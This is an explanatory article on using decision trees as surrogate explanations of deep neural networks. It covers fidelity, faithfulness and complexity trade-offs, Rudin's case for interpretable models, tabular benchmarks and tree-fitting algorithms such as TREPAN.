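# Fidelity and Simplicity in Explanation Models: Decision Trees as Explanations of Deep Networks

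## What it means to explain a network with a simpler model

A surrogate is a simple model that engineers train to imitate a complicated one, so that people can read the simple model as an explanation. The complicated model is usually a deep neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as "approve", through many layers of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic bit by bit until the outputs fit a large set of examples. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, puts the count of these numbers in the millions. Anyone with the file can print them, but a bank could not learn from the printout why one applicant got a loan and the next did not.

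The network under study is the target network, and a common surrogate for it is a decision tree. A decision tree starts with one question about the input. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the tree's output. The usual measures of a tree's size are its number of leaves and its depth, which is the largest number of questions on any path from the first question to a leaf. Trees are attractive as explanations because every path is also a rule. As *ReasonX* (2026) notes, the path that an input follows is a conjunction of conditions, so each result comes with a reason, such as "steady income and low debt, therefore approve".

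Researchers have extracted trees from networks since the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN queries a trained network and grows a tree from its outputs. The same basic arrangement appears in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which describes a "teacher" model and a readable surrogate that approximates it. Training a simpler model on the outputs of a more complex one is also called distillation.

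### A loan network with three conditions

Take a network that decides on loans from three yes/no facts: whether the applicant has a steady income, low existing debt and a clean repayment record. Suppose that, whatever goes on in its layers, it approves an applicant when at least two of the three conditions hold. The conditions combine in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, the network approves half of all applicants. This tree reproduces its decisions exactly:

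```
Steady income?
├─ yes: Low debt?
│        ├─ yes: APPROVE
│        └─ no:  Clean record?
│                 ├─ yes: APPROVE
│                 └─ no:  REFUSE
└─ no:  Low debt?
         ├─ yes: Clean record?
         │        ├─ yes: APPROVE
         │        └─ no:  REFUSE
         └─ no:  REFUSE
```

The tree has a depth of three and six leaves. This is large for a rule that fits in one short sentence, and a reader might reasonably ask for a smaller tree. The table shows the best result possible at each depth.

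| Greatest depth allowed | Cases in which the best tree agrees with the network | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| 3 | 8 of 8 | 100% |

With no questions, the tree has to give everyone the same answer, which matches the network in four of the eight cases. With one question, it can use the rule "approve if the income is steady". The network approves three of the four cases with a steady income and refuses three of the four without one, so this rule matches it in six of the eight.

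The second question, about debt, doesn't make the tree match the network in any more cases, even though debt affects the network's output exactly as much as income does. Before this question, the tree approves all four applicants with a steady income and matches the network on three. The question splits the four into two pairs. The network approves both applicants with low debt, as the tree already did. Of the two with high debt, the network approves only the one with a clean record, so a leaf that gives both the same answer matches it on one. The total is still three. The same happens for applicants without a steady income, with approvals and refusals reversed.

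So the second question only narrows down where the errors are, and a third question is needed to remove them. The repayment record matters only when the other two conditions conflict. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

The percentages in the table measure fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the target network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is agreement with the true answers. For the loan network, the true answer might be whether the applicant would repay. The network can be wrong about that, and a tree that copies it perfectly will make the same mistakes.

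Craven and Shavlik measured both fidelity and accuracy on the same test examples. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, their tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of examples and gave the correct answer on 87.6%. Fidelity can also exceed accuracy, and by a much wider margin. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's predictions. This surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.67 against the true costs. An ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, and the network itself reached 0.87. The ordinary linear model would therefore have been the better choice for understanding insurance costs, though the surrogate would still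 be the one to use for understanding what the network predicts.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Its worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not describe how the model reached that prediction.

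Perfect fidelity does not establish that a surrogate is faithful. The loan tree above begins with income, but it could begin with any of the three conditions and then test either of the remaining two on each side, so twelve different six-leaf trees match the network in all eight cases. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, one of these trees gives income and debt as the reasons for approval, and another gives income and the repayment record. The network may just count how many conditions are met and check whether there are at least two, without testing them in any order. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using fidelity as a test of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The twelve trees are a counterexample if the order of the questions counts as part of the reasoning.

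*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of the same problem in large models. It tests how well one language model can stand in for another, using eleven models. This is a looser sense of "surrogate", since the stand-in need not be simple. The researchers compared how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" on a set of yes/no reading questions, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how far each deletion moved that leaning. The median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.72 for the leanings and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. The gap narrows among questions with the same true answer and reverses where both models answer correctly, so part of the higher figure reflects agreement on yes or no. Even so, the result makes it risky to infer that models giving the same answers do so for the same reasons.

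*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They rely on indirect tests, and the conclusions vary across tasks and models. A high-fidelity tree can therefore support the claim that a certain kind of applicant gets approved, but not, on its own, the claim that the network used income first.

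Usage varies, so it helps to check which sense a writer means. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) puts faithfulness and fidelity under a single heading. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) separates them, but calls matching predictions "external fidelity" and matching the decision process "internal fidelity."

### The price of a leaf

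Choosing a surrogate means trading fidelity against size, and most methods state the trade in roughly this form:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \big[\, D(f, g) + \lambda\, C(g) \,\big]$$

Here *f* is the target network and *G* is the family of candidate surrogates *g*, for instance all decision trees over the available features. *D* measures disagreement, such as the share of inputs on which *f* and *g* differ. *C* measures complexity, such as the number of leaves. The best surrogate is the candidate with the lowest total. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the objective in this form and lists tree depth and rule count among the possible measures of complexity. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) has an influential earlier version, which also adds measures of unfaithfulness and complexity and offers depth as the complexity measure for trees.

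The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily complexity counts against a tree. If *C* counts leaves and λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it removes disagreement on at least one case in a hundred. In the loan example, a bare leaf scores 0.5 + λ, the one-question tree scores 0.25 + 2λ, and the exact tree scores 6λ. The exact tree has the lowest score when λ is below 1/16, the one-question tree when λ is between 1/16 and 1/4, and the bare leaf, which gives every applicant the same answer, when λ is above 1/4. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) warns that too high a λ can similarly leave a set of if-then rules empty.

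In the loan example, a four-leaf tree can agree with the network in seven cases of eight by matching it exactly on applicants with a steady income and refusing everyone else. This tree scores 0.125 + 4λ, which ties with the two-leaf and six-leaf trees at λ = 1/16 and is worse than one of them at every other value. The best tree therefore jumps from two leaves to six as λ falls below 1/16.

*Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) uses the same kind of sum, but counts errors against the true answers, whereas a surrogate would count disagreements with the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that one can convert such methods by replacing the true answers with the teacher's outputs. Two theorems in Hu, Rudin and Seltzer show how λ limits the questions in the best tree. A question that reduces the error by λ or less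 can belong in the best tree only if at least one of its branches leads to another question. The loan tree's second question is an example. Also, at least a fraction 2λ of the data must reach every question in the best tree. With λ at 0.01, the best tree leaves out any question that would reach fewer than 2% of applicants, however much it matters to them.

The choice of λ reflects a judgement about how much the reader can take in, and it can't be determined from the data. Some methods use a fixed size limit instead of a penalty, which requires the same judgement. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 questions, the number in a complete tree of depth four.

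It also matters how size is measured. Depth limits how much a person must read to follow one decision, while the number of leaves is the number of separate rules. When every feature is yes/no, a tree always has one more leaf than it has questions, so, as *Branches* (2024) observes, it makes no difference which of the two the objective penalises. But counting questions can make a tree seem simpler than it is. Craven and Shavlik allowed questions of the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", and one such question reproduces the whole loan network with two leaves. Because the reader must still check three facts, they also counted the symbols inside the questions, which gives the one-question tree a size of three. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the cognitive effort an explanation requires, but acknowledge that the formulas in use measure size in one form or another.

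### One applicant or all of them

The surrogates discussed so far are global, meaning they imitate the network on all inputs, whereas a local surrogate imitates it only near a single input. LIME, a local method by Ribeiro and colleagues, generates variations on the input, collects the network's outputs for them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the closest variations the most weight.

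A network is easier to explain over a narrower region of inputs. Among applicants with a steady income, the loan network's rule reduces to "approve if debt is low or the record is clean", and a tree with three leaves matches it exactly. Narrowing the region also reduces coverage, the share of possible inputs for which the explanation is meant to hold, in this case to one half. The same tree agrees with the network in only two of the four cases where applicants lack a steady income.

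In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) treat coverage as a third quantity alongside fidelity and complexity. In one experiment, they trained a network on a toy problem with two features and fitted linear surrogates to samples from circles of different sizes around a single point. Fidelity rose as the circles shrank, but the weight on one feature changed sign, from positive in the widest circle to negative in the narrower ones. The claim that a feature counts in favour of a result can thus be correct for one region around a point and wrong for another region around the same point, so a local explanation is of little use without the region it applies to.

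The choice of surrogate depends on who will read it. Developers look for faults in the network as a whole. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) uses global trees to examine why some models perform worse than others and whether a model depends on prejudiced features. Auditors and regulators also need broad coverage because they check for safety and fairness across everyone the system affects.

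A refused applicant wants to know only what would have changed the result. For someone whose only strength is a steady income, either lower debt or a clean record would have been enough, and one path of the exact tree, with its neighbouring leaves, shows this. The one-question tree would mislead this person because it predicts approval where the network refused. Subhash and colleagues add that a list of changes for a loan applicant should be short and contain no false leads, because people may act on it. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions may accept some false leads and a much longer explanation to avoid missing a real discovery.

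## Deciding whether to explain the network or replace it

An organisation that uses a surrogate has to maintain two models, the network that makes the decisions and the tree that describes them. If a tree could make the decisions equally well, the organisation would need neither the network nor a surrogate. A model that makes the decisions itself and is simple enough to read directly is usually called an inherently interpretable model. Its explanation can't differ from what the model does, because the model is its own explanation.

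### Rudin's argument for replacing the network

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of replacement. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a surrogate is either wrong or unnecessary. If it differs from the network on some inputs, it is wrong about those inputs, and if it never differs, people could use it instead of the network. In the loan example, the one-question tree is wrong about a quarter of applicants, and the six-leaf tree could replace the network.

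Rudin considers a surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time. One explanation in ten is then wrong, and someone who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is wrong. Rudin concludes that people should trust neither the explanation nor the network.

A surrogate can also give the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that never uses it. In that case the surrogate's predictions would be accurate, but a defendant who read "high risk because of race" would learn something false about the tool.

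Rudin then points to a replacement for COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions to COMPAS. This is good evidence that a very short model can match an elaborate tool, but COMPAS isn't a deep network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin suspects that people could understand it if its owner published it.

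Two of Rudin's other cases do involve machine learning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Reading the models led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box (a model that people can't read) and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the FICO data.

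### Why a simple and accurate model might exist

Rudin attributes these results to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 term for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The twelve trees that reproduce the loan network are a small example.

The set of all the good models is the Rashomon set. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it for decision trees up to a given depth as

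$$R = \{\, T : S(T) \le (1+\varepsilon)\, S(T^*) \,\}$$

Here *S(T)* is the tree's error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf, *T\** is the tree with the lowest score, and ε is the tolerance. If the best tree scores 0.20 and ε is 0.05, the set contains every tree that scores 0.21 or less. Arslan and colleagues note that with only ten features and a depth of four, there may be more than a trillion such trees.

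Breiman also believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues against this using his own Rashomon effect, the idea that many different models can perform about equally well. The argument starts from noise, as when two loan applicants have identical records but only one repays. Such noise makes a complicated model do worse on new cases than on the cases used to train it. Analysts respond by moving to a simpler family of models, and a larger share of the models in that family perform about equally well. Simple functions can also approximate many complicated ones, as a smooth curve can run close to a wiggly one. So if the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one.

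The loan example shows how noise favours the smaller tree. Suppose the network's decision is right for a share *p* of the applicants in each of the eight groups. The six-leaf tree makes the same decisions, so its accuracy is also *p*. The one-question tree agrees with the network in six groups and gives the opposite answer in two, so its accuracy is 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*). The difference in accuracy is (*p* − 0.5)/2. When the network is always right, the larger tree is 25 percentage points more accurate. When the network is right 60% of the time, the difference is only 5 points, which could easily be due to chance in a test on 200 applicants.

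However, the one-question tree's fidelity is 75% in both cases. Repayment is noisy, but a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so the outputs a surrogate learns from have no noise. Rudin's argument is therefore a reason to expect that a small tree can replace a network on noisy data, but not that it can imitate one.

Rudin says the argument requires enough noise and simple models that can approximate the complex ones well. The second condition is hard to check in advance. A large Rashomon set of trees doesn't establish it, because the set contains trees that perform nearly as well as the best tree, which may itself be much less accurate than the network.

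Good trees can also be hard to find. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that even a large Rashomon set is only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of all candidate models. Rudin (2025) argues that this difficulty misled Breiman, who gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Breiman was judging trees built with CART, a 1984 method that picks one question at a time, whereas newer algorithms search for the best small tree as a whole.

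Rudin also counts models other than decision trees as simple, including scorecards, which add up points, and additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the values. So evidence that interpretable models match complex ones doesn't always show that a single tree does.

### How much accuracy a single tree gives up

Many comparisons of "trees" with neural networks use ensembles, not single trees. Boosting methods such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost build trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and combine their outputs. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) points out that a person can read each tree, but that the prediction comes from many of them. For someone who needs an explanation, a boosted ensemble is as much of a black box as a network.

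*XNNTab* (2025) tests single trees, XGBoost and an ordinary neural network on the same seven datasets. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight. The dataset names are the paper's abbreviations.

| Dataset | Single tree | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.796 |
| CH | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.751 |
| CR | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.693 |
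| SB | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| CO | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.870 |
| GE | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.632 |
| CA | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.955 |

The single tree is 1 to 5 points behind the network on six of the seven datasets, and 18 points behind on GE. The boosted ensemble is ahead of the single tree on all seven datasets, by up to 19 points. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) similarly finds that single trees typically can't reach high performance on more complex real-world tables.

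Other interpretable models often come closer than a single tree to the accuracy of a more complex model. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. On the student data, XGBoost was right 89% of the time, a single tree 82%, and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, 88%. On the housing data, the figures were 89%, 86% and 88%. Replacing XGBoost with logistic regression would have lowered accuracy by 1 point on each dataset, compared with 7 points on the student data and 3 on the housing data for a tree.

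Additive models do well too. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real-world datasets, an additive model called the Explainable Boosting Machine averaged 0.908 and LightGBM averaged 0.909. The paper's own more compact models trailed the leading methods by 0.6 to 1.4 points on average. On the Adult Income dataset, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.928 for the Explainable Boosting Machine and 0.927 for XGBoost.

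It is hard to predict on which datasets an interpretable model can replace a network without losing accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a study of nearly 100 classification datasets in which a more explainable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of them. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested interpretable methods, including greedy trees and optimised sparse trees, on 216 real datasets. On tasks with a numerical target, additive models and fitted formulas usually did best. On classification tasks there was no stable ranking, and measurable properties of the dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best, so an engineer has to try several.

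A replacement must also meet a higher standard than before. Boosted ensembles were the strongest general method for tables until tabular foundation models overtook them. These are large networks pretrained on many tables. Given a new table of labelled examples as input, they predict the missing labels without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) beat XGBoost's default settings on every classification dataset with up to 10,000 rows and 500 features, and on 87% of larger ones. Its successors have done better still, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives the following results on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets.

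| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | Foundation model | 1910 | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1866 | 7.0% |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1631 | 11.0% |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | Network trained on each table | 1474 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1404 | 16.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1352 | 17.1% |
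| XGBoost, default settings | Boosted trees | 1203 | 20.1% |

Elo rates models by how often they beat each other, but it doesn't show by how much. On the usual scale, the difference between TabPFN-3.5 and LightGBM means that TabPFN-3.5 would win about 93% of comparisons. Improvability measures how far a model falls short of the best model on each dataset, so lower is better, but it can exaggerate tiny differences. Prior Labs found that most of the gap in improvability between TabPFN-3.5 and a rival came from two datasets on which every leading model was nearly perfect, with AUCs above 0.997.

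Foundation models' gains over boosted trees look smaller when measured in plain accuracy, at least for the models of late 2025. *TabTune* (2025) reports an average accuracy of about 0.85 to 0.88 for foundation models and 0.83 to 0.86 for boosted trees. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) finds gains typically under one point on four datasets (Adult, Higgs, Housing and Wine). On Adult, XGBoost beat one foundation model by 1.7 points.

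Foundation models now beat tuned boosted trees on most of a varied set of real tables, which weakens Rudin's claim in the 2025 paper that complex networks have made no progress on many noisy problems and can't make any. Still, a gain of one or two points is compatible with Rudin's broader view that methods perform similarly on noisy data. Prior Labs' published TabArena results don't include single trees, so there is no direct figure for how far a small tree falls behind the best foundation model. A tree that already trails XGBoost by several points will probably trail TabPFN-3.5 by more.

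The Rashomon effect applies to these networks as well. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined three foundation models with accuracies between 0.854 and 0.864 on 49 datasets. One behaves as if it takes a weighted vote among similar labelled rows, and another as if it compares each new row with the average of each class. Applying either model's rule to the other's internal data cut accuracy by 33 to 40 points. An organisation that switches from one network to a similarly accurate one can't assume that the old explanation still holds.

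### Images and text

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. An image is a grid of pixel values. A decision tree could test whether the pixel in row 120, column 85 is brighter than some threshold, but that pixel would show a different part of the scene if the photographer had moved the camera slightly. A reader couldn't learn why such a tree classified an image as a dog, even from a short path through it. Text has a similar problem because the effect of a word depends on the words around it.

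Rudin's 2025 paper also treats images and language as problems with little noise, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. For such problems, the Rashomon argument gives little reason to expect a simple model to do as well as a complex one, and complex networks do dominate both fields. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that trees become large and cumbersome when there are many features, and that they don't outperform networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

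For images, Rudin proposes changing the network. The main example in the 2018 paper is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarity scores, so the comparisons shown to the user are part of the calculation. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks, though training takes more work. But the similarity scores still come from many layers of arithmetic, so a user can see that the network matched two heads but may not be able to tell whether it did so because of colour, shape or background.

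### The case for keeping the network

One reply to Rudin's dilemma is that a surrogate's errors need not be hidden. A bank can run the network and the tree on the same applicant, and if they disagree, it can withhold the tree's explanation or warn the reader. In the loan example, this check would catch every error that the one-question tree makes. It can't catch a tree that gives the correct output for the wrong reason, so Rudin's race example remains a serious objection. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and a surrogate with that label can still be useful.

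The other half of the dilemma assumes that whoever has the surrogate is free to replace the network. An auditor or a regulator usually isn't, because the network is already in use and belongs to someone else. The auditor's job is to find out how that network behaves, and a better model of loan repayment would not show this. Developers looking for faults are in the same position. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine. Rudin says an interpretable model would have exposed the fault, but grants that an explanation of the black box would have too.

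Accuracy also matters. Local officials who can inspect only a quarter of houses want a model that picks the right ones as often as possible. In Bell and colleagues' test on the King County data, XGBoost was right about 85% of the houses it ranked in the top quarter and the single tree was right about 78%, a difference of 70 houses in every thousand visits. The tree did match a random forest, another kind of tree ensemble, so complexity alone did not produce the gain. But a public body that gives up XGBoost for a readable model should know how much accuracy it is losing. In medicine, a similar gap could mean missed diagnoses.

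Interpretable models can also take more resources to build. Rudin acknowledges that they may require heavy computation and expert knowledge of the field, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to make them. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce sparse models took much longer to train. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions this extra effort is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do, which is persuasive for bail decisions but less so for film recommendations.

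A surrogate can replace a network, but high fidelity doesn't make it the best replacement. Prior Labs sells a tool that distils the foundation model TabPFN-2.5 into a small network or a tree ensemble that is faster and keeps most of its accuracy. The tool's purpose is speed, and a tree ensemble isn't readable. A single distilled tree could be readable, but a model trained directly on the real outcomes could still be more accurate. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the linear surrogate was much less accurate than a linear model trained on the true costs. Any candidate replacement should therefore be compared on accuracy with models trained this way.

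### Whether people understand the replacement

The argument for replacement also assumes that people can understand interpretable models. Bell and colleagues tested this in two online surveys with 168 participants each. In one, people who worked in education saw models of student failure; in the other, people who worked in real estate saw models of house prices. The system had four versions: a decision tree with its diagram, a linear regression with its formula, a black box, and the same black box with SHAP charts, which show how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Each participant saw one interpretable version and one black-box version, in random order.

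For each system, participants predicted the model's output from the record of a student or a house, and named the feature that most affected the model's output overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was. Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes on either task. Participants in both surveys rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

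On the second task, participants who saw trees scored lowest. Many chose the feature at the top of the diagram, or one near the bottom, even though the instructions included information about which features mattered most. Of the 76 people who saw the tree in the housing survey, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third. Of the 84 who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the same feature. The feature at the top of a tree isn't necessarily the most important. In the loan tree, income comes first, but all three conditions affect the network's decisions equally.

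The study has several weaknesses as evidence against replacement. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that two groups perform equally. All participants, including those who saw the plain black box, received a summary of each feature's importance, which is already a kind of explanation. Bell and colleagues say that the wording of the second task confused some participants, who named the most important feature for the record in front of them instead of for the model as a whole. Participants also didn't have to find a fault or challenge a decision, the uses Rudin has in mind.

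Readers are likely to make the same mistakes with a surrogate tree, which explains a network, as with a tree that replaces one, because both use the same diagram. They may also mistake a correct reading of the surrogate for a correct account of the network.

### When to replace and when to explain

An organisation that is free to choose its model should first train a small optimised tree, an additive model and a logistic regression on the true outcomes, tune them as carefully as the network, and compare all four on new data. The test should resemble the intended use. Prior Labs notes that models that lead on standard benchmarks can lose that lead when the new cases come from a different hospital or a later year. Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task, which would make this comparison routine.

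Replacing the network is better when the features are meaningful, the outcomes are noisy, the measured accuracy gap is small and a wrong decision can seriously harm someone. Lending and bail decisions often meet these conditions. An additive model is the better replacement if it matches the network's accuracy and a small tree doesn't, but someone still has to check that its readers can follow it. The Rashomon effect, where several models are equally accurate, is an advantage here because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them.

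Explaining the network is the better choice when the inputs are images or text, when the network is more accurate by a margin that matters, or when the network itself is under investigation. It may also be the only choice for someone who can't replace the network. In all these cases, the engineer has to train the tree on the network's outputs rather than on the actual outcomes, which would be used to train a replacement.

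## Fitting a decision tree to a trained network

A surrogate learns from the network's outputs instead of the true answers, so its labels are easy to produce. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it can run its network on any application, real or invented, in a fraction of a second.

The procedure has five steps:

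1. Choose a set of inputs similar to those that the explanation should cover.
2. Run the network on each input and record its output.
3. Grow a tree that predicts the recorded outputs from the input features.
4. Limit the tree's size, for example by capping its depth, by requiring a minimum number of inputs at each leaf, or by cutting back branches that add little.
5. Compare the tree with the network on fresh inputs, which played no part in growing the tree or choosing its size.

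*On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) follows this procedure for networks that classify polynomials by their roots. It fits a tree to a network's predictions on the training data, then measures fidelity and accuracy separately on a test set.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) give a larger example in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, with networks that steer teams of five to seven simulated drones. They recorded 100,000 situations along with the action the network chose in each, fitted a tree for each drone, and tested the trees on 20,000 further situations. The trees chose the same action as the network 97.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% when they could use only the drones' 14 raw measurements. The improvement came from 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest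 target. A tree can test such a distance in one question but would need many to work it out from coordinates.

These trees are far too big for a person to read. Each had about 1,801 leaves with a depth limit of 15 and about 4,201 with a limit of 20. This size works for Farooq and Iqbal because they pass the trees to software that estimates collision risk.

The fifth step matters because a tree that grows without limit will match the network on every input used to fit it, as long as the network always gives the same output for the same input. Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, fitted trees to a small neural network trained on FICO's credit data. Fidelity was 94.2% at a depth of 6 (101 nodes, counting both questions and leaves), 99.3% at a depth of 10 (291 nodes), and 100% at a depth of 14 (325 nodes). Di Castro and Bertini don't report measuring fidelity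 on fresh inputs, so the 100% may only mean that the tree was large enough to store the examples used to fit it.

### How the algorithm chooses a question

Most tree-growing algorithms, including CART and C4.5, are greedy. They start with all the inputs in one group, try every available question, keep the one that best separates the network's outputs, and repeat this within each resulting group. For a numerical feature such as debt, each question compares the value with a threshold, such as "is debt below $5,000?" or "is debt below $6,000?"

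To compare questions, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is, known as its impurity. A common choice is entropy. If the network approves a share *p* of the inputs in a group, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 when the network gives every input in the group the same output and 1 when it approves exactly half. A question that divides *n* inputs into a left group of *n_L* and a right group of *n_R* gets the score

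$$\frac{n_L}{n}H(p_L) + \frac{n_R}{n}H(p_R)$$

The algorithm picks the question with the lowest score. The fall in entropy that a question produces is its information gain.

In the loan example, the network approves four of the eight cases, so the entropy at the top of the tree is 1. Asking about income splits the cases into two groups of four, one with three approvals and the other with a single approval. Each group has an entropy of 0.811, so the gain is 0.189. Asking about debt or the repayment record gives the same gain, so the choice of first question is arbitrary.

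In the group with a steady income, asking about debt separates a pair that the network approves, with an entropy of 0, from a pair with one approval and one refusal, with an entropy of 1. The average is 0.5, a gain of 0.311. As the earlier table showed, this question doesn't reduce the number of errors, so an algorithm that counted errors would measure no improvement. The split lowers the average entropy because it produces a pure group and leaves the difficult cases together. Gini impurity, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for two outputs, has the same advantage over counting errors.

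When several questions have nearly equal gains, a slightly different sample of inputs can change the tree's first question and everything below it. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that getting the same surrogate from repeated runs takes a significant amount of data.

### Why deep trees run short of data

Each extra level of questions spreads the same inputs over more branches. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, so 10,000 inputs average about ten per leaf. If the network approves 80% of all the inputs that could reach a leaf, the chance that ten random ones are all approvals is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The algorithm would then treat the group as pure and stop splitting, and the leaf would disagree with the network on about one in five of the inputs that could reach it.

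Small groups also make it hard to tell which leaves to trust. *ReasonX* gives each leaf of a surrogate its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the network and the tree give the same output there. If a leaf agrees with the network on nine of ten test inputs, a 95% confidence interval for its fidelity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Someone who trains a surrogate tree can get more training data by generating inputs and running the network on them, even when there is no way to collect more true outcomes.

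### TREPAN

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, generates inputs for whichever branch it is working on. If the branch covers applicants with a steady income and high debt, TREPAN keeps those two features fixed, draws random values for the others, and runs the network on the results. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs, real and generated, to choose each question, however deep in the tree.

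The algorithm begins by labelling the training examples with the network's outputs. It then repeatedly expands the leaf with the largest value of

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 90%, scores 0.04. A leaf that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 50%, scores 0.05 and so comes first.

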